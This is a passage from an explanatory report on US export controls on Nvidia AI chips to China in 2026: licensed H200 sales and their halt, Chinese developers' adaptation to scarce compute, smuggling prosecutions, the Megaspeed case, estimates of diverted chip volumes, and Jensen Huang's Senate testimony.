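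James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put that permission at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. A Chinese-language summary of the Financial Times report, 中财网's *英伟达H200芯片小批量入华 字节腾讯各获万片* (2026), gives the same limit and adds that some had to go to Hong Kong for use there. At that limit, ten companies could have bought a million chips.

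Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

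The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Express Tribune. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, that would buy roughly 90,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Earlier sales can't explain much of the gap, because Kessler's statement in mid-July covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. The sources may have overstated the stockpile. If they didn't, most of the chips came through other sellers, or Nvidia had not yet counted them as sales.

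Nvidia's figure is more reliable, and it implies that legal sales reached about an eighth of the May ceiling. Reported deliveries to the mainland total only tens of thousands of chips. At that volume, the H200 can't have taken much business from Huawei, though the Trump administration had hoped it would, or given Chinese developers the surge in computing power that critics of the sales had feared.

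### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

Beijing's refusal to admit the chips would be reason enough for Nvidia to stop selling them, since it had little to gain by sending more to wait in Hong Kong. The sales had also become awkward in Washington. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) noted that they faced closer scrutiny after the reports about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for chips sent to overseas data centres serving Chinese companies,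 due to take effect in 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, a phrase that could describe either government's policy.

Weak demand was not the cause. By the end of October, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server, or roughly four times the reported price of a licensed H200.

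Companies were also trying to buy much weaker Nvidia products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, and US controls allow its sale to China. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards, about twice what Nvidia expected to make for the whole world in 2027. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5–10% of the quantities they requested.

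Some of those orders were probably inflated, because buyers who expect to receive only a small share of what they request have an incentive to request more. Even so, the orders support what Tobin heard in Shanghai in 2025. After four years of controls and more than a year of official discouragement, the companies still wanted Nvidia chips.

The popularity of such cards also helps explain IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia had delivered hardly any licensed H200s by then, so nearly all of the chips counted must have been other products.

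### How Chinese developers work with scarce computing power

A year after Tobin's report from Shanghai, visitors to the 2026 conference found that companies still wanted more advanced chips but had learned to work with too few. Graylin and colleagues call the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". One drawback is the engineering time developers have to spend adapting their models to each domestic chip. Practitioners described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one rated them below the H100.

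Chinese developers have adapted mainly by using different chips for training and running models. They still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners outside China, but they are more willing to run finished models on Chinese chips. At the conference, Huawei and smaller chipmakers such as Moore Threads, Biren and MetaX displayed large clusters labeled as ready for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others.

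One exception to this division is Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is better evidence of progress than a label on an exhibition stand, but training one version of a model doesn't show that Huawei's chips can match Nvidia's on cost or reliability.

Huawei still compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend chips so closely that software can treat them much like a single computer. This should particularly help with training "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text and so need to move a lot of data between chips. Paul Triolo, one of the visitors, also expected the machine to suit large-scale inference. His colleague Alvin Wang Graylin thought linking chips this way would do much less to lower the cost of each answer.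 Both could be right, since a machine can serve many users and still be expensive to run.

The visitors' accounts come mostly from conversations with people in the Chinese industry, who have an interest in convincing Americans that the controls are futile. Their admissions of weakness are therefore more telling than their boasts. They said Chinese factories were about five years from having usable extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest chip patterns. They also wanted access to TSMC's factories, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying to get off American restriction lists.

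Graylin concluded that the controls do hinder work at the frontier, but that further tightening would achieve less now that companies have reorganised around the shortage. Supporters of the controls can reply that the extra engineering work and the two-generation gap are what the controls were meant to produce. They can also point to congressional projections that China won't have a domestic equivalent of the H200 until 2028, about four years after Nvidia began selling it.

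Triolo expected Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, to move to Huawei's machines in stages, starting with inference and with adjusting models they had already trained. They would move their largest training runs only once the Atlas 950 had proved reliable, or if relying on Nvidia became too risky. Nvidia's halt in November made that risk more concrete, but Huawei had scheduled the full machine for the last quarter of 2026, so developers had had little time to test it.

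## How do restricted chips still reach Chinese users?

Washington has never approved Nvidia's Blackwell chips for sale to China, yet Chinese developers train their best models on them. Some of the chips are smuggled into China, which breaks American law. Developers also rent time on chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, which that law usually allows.

The New York Times has investigated the smuggling, covering the chip market in Shenzhen in August 2024 and Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in October 2025. Published accounts of this work credit Tobin's colleagues, including Ana Swanson, but do not name Tobin.

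### Smuggling through false buyers

The Times found dozens of suppliers of banned chips in Shenzhen, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. One trader showed reporters evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that the manufacturer would have charged about $50 million for those chips, roughly half the smuggled price.

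The traders could work fairly openly because selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, although sending them there without an American licence is a crime.

The Times also identified 12 state-affiliated buyers with help from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records. Some of the chips went to research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters, the kind of use BIS had cited to justify its rules. The Times found no evidence that the chips came directly from Nvidia.

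American prosecutions show more clearly how chips leave the legal market. In Operation Gatekeeper, the Justice Department pursued a network that dealt in at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran the Texas company Hao Global, confessed to his part, and officers arrested two other businessmen, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. The Wire China reported that Hsu had falsely told the supplier, Lenovo, that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. After BIS agents stopped one shipment in Atlanta, the network allegedly relabeled the chips in warehouses near New York. The department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day Trump approved H200 sales to China.

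In a smaller case, prosecutors accused four people in November 2025 of smuggling hundreds of GPUs (Gerut, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, 2025). A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips (Gerut, 2026). Liaw and two others allegedly sold servers to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia and coordinated the servers' shipment to China (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026). Super Micro said it was cooperating with the authorities.

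In May, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified the buyer of the chips as a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort. People familiar with the matter said Alibaba was one of several final customers.

Taiwanese prosecutors brought their own case in August 2026, charging nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) reported that 74 of the servers in the case reached China and that officers seized another 56 at Taiwan's border. Eight of the defendants face charges of breach of trust and forging documents. Taiwanese courts don't enforce American export controls, so prosecutors have to find an offence under Taiwanese law.

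### Buying and renting outside China

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary and keep them abroad. Since October 2023 the rules have required a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is located. But a seller may not know who owns its customer, or may not check carefully. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance meant to stop these purchases.

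At least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). A sale from one American company to another isn't an export, so the licensing rules generally apply only when the chips leave the country. Some Chinese-owned companies in the United States later leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which summarises the CBS findings.

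Instead of buying chips, a developer in China can rent computing time from the operator of a foreign data centre. The developer sends its data over the internet and gets back a trained model, so no chip enters China. Epoch AI describes this as generally permitted under the rules in force in April 2026, as long as the customer isn't on a sanctions list and the work isn't for a prohibited use.

Many in Congress see little difference between renting and smuggling. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, chairman Tim Scott complained about Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. According to the transcript that Hendrix published, he said such workarounds "evade or outright violate" the controls, though a company that evades a rule may still be obeying it.

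Washington has more control over a rented chip than a smuggled one because the operator can cut off a customer, but this helps little once the customer has finished training its model.

The rules on renting are due to tighten in February 2027, when the Commerce Department's new licence requirement for overseas data centres takes effect. Commerce has said it will require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for companies based in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Because licences apply to shipments, the change may have less effect on chips already in foreign data centres.

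### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is an important case because investigators don't know whether it broke the law. Keeping its chips in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese customers may have been legal, but sending them on to China without a licence would have been a crime.

The Times started looking into Megaspeed in August 2025. *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026) reproduces an interview with Swanson and her colleague Tripp Mickle about their reporting. Swanson said the clincher was a set of trade records showing huge shipments of Blackwell equipment from California to Malaysia. Their October article found that Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

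Later reporting raised the total for Megaspeed, which imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which left some 50,000 unaccounted for.

Jensen Huang told the Senate hearing that data centres often keep new computers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, so an inspector might miss some, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). But he also said Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

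The no-sell list didn't stop the supply. A Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received more than $800 million of Nvidia technology between October 2025 and February 2026, according to shipping records described in Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026), which summarises a later Times investigation. Huang told senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the news, like everyone else. That is a weak defence for a company selling equipment on this scale, although some of the equipment may have come through server makers rather than directly from Nvidia.

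Huang's affair with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, raised the question of whether Megaspeed had protection. The Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that she passed information to Chinese intelligence officers. Huang said he had never given her sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy. He admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about the relationship.

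Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, worried investigators when he contacted them in August 2025 during their inquiry into whether Megaspeed smuggled chips. The case later moved to the Justice Department, which is still investigating. וייזברג (2026) notes in *הקשר בין הואנג למרגלת הסינית*, an Israeli summary of the Times's findings, that nobody has shown that Nvidia caused the investigation to stall.

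### Why the totals differ so much

Counts of restricted chips reaching China range from a few dozen to more than a million. Epoch AI gives its totals in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| What was counted | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and institutes | 56 chips, $1.7 million | July 2025 to January 2026 |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 |
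| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | 2024 to 2025 |
| Super Micro indictment | About $2.5 billion | 2024 to 2025 |
| Public allegations added together | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents | To the end of 2025 |
| Modelled total, including undetected smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 |

The smallest figures come from C4ADS (2026), which searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted chips. The universities bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials, and most had ties to the government and the defence industry. This is good evidence about particular buyers but a poor guide to the total, because it includes only chips named in documents, and smugglers have a reason to leave the names out. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

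Prosecutors count what they can connect to a defendant, and one case can produce several totals. The $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper includes attempted exports, such as the shipment BIS stopped in Atlanta. Epoch AI lists only 1,776 H100s from Hao Global as having reached China, which would have cost around $50 million. In the Super Micro case, the servers that went to the Southeast Asian company were worth $2.5 billion. The indictment alleges that most of them went on to China, but it specifically identifies only $510 million worth that did.

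Epoch AI based its figure of almost 300,000 on indictments and investigative journalism. That figure is about a quarter of the computing power China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. But the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for roughly nine-tenths of Epoch's figure, and the Megaspeed entry counts all 50,000 missing GPUs as diverted. Excluding Megaspeed and counting only the $510 million of Super Micro servers would bring the total below 60,000.

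The figure could also be far too low, since it leaves out undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI accounted for this in two ways. One method discounts the allegations for error and then assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, which gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gives 700,000. Combining the two gives the estimate of 660,000, about three times the computing power of all the H20s China imported before the April 2025 ban.

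The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Estimates from the think tank CNAS and the publication ChinaTalk are broadly similar, but they provide little independent support because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate.

The firmest conclusion is that smuggling had become a significant source of China's computing power by the end of 2025. It is still unknown whether it supplied about a fifth of the total or more than half. It is also unclear what has happened since. Black-market prices for H200 servers roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, which could mean that enforcement reduced supply or that demand grew faster than supply.

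### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

In 2024 Nvidia said it followed the rules but couldn't control its whole distribution chain. In July 2025 it told the Financial Times there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer. The Financial Times had found that smugglers moved $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. It found no sign that Nvidia was involved or knew about the sales. Huang also argued in 2025 that a Blackwell system, at nearly two tons, was too big to smuggle.

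Nvidia's denial is hard to reconcile with Huang's later Senate testimony. He said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by July 2025. Nvidia may have meant only that it had not confirmed any diversion, but it had much more reason for suspicion than its statement suggested.

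A Taiwanese indictment also undercut the argument about weight. It quoted a defendant asking for a driver to bring a forklift, Raw Story reported. By October 2026, American officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026).

On 3 December Huang publicly changed his position. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and never knowingly diverted chips. He said the smuggling happened somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer".

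That admission concerns the supply chain, not Nvidia's own conduct. Under American export law, a seller can be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that goods were going to a prohibited buyer, and deliberately ignoring warning signs is no defence. The dispute is therefore over how much Nvidia could have known about where its chips were going.

The Times found some conspicuous warning signs. One reseller bought $28 million of Nvidia technology for a supposed customer in Singapore that had no phone number and claimed to apply blockchain to e-cigarettes. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. Teter had called government reporting requirements "a nightmare" and argued that they should apply only to sales above $1 billion. With that threshold, Nvidia would not have had to report the e-cigarette order, or even a single sale as large as everything Megaspeed's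 subsidiary received after the ban.

None of this proves that Nvidia's leaders knew where the chips were going. Rakesh Bhandari, of the University of California, Berkeley, said the Times's report left it unclear how much of the smuggling stemmed from wilful blindness among those leaders. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, told Huang she couldn't tell whether his ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence".

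Huang's explanation that the supply chain is too complicated to track is also an argument for the Chip Security Act, because reliable location tracking or inventory checks could have shown whether Megaspeed's missing GPUs were still in their boxes in Southeast Asia.
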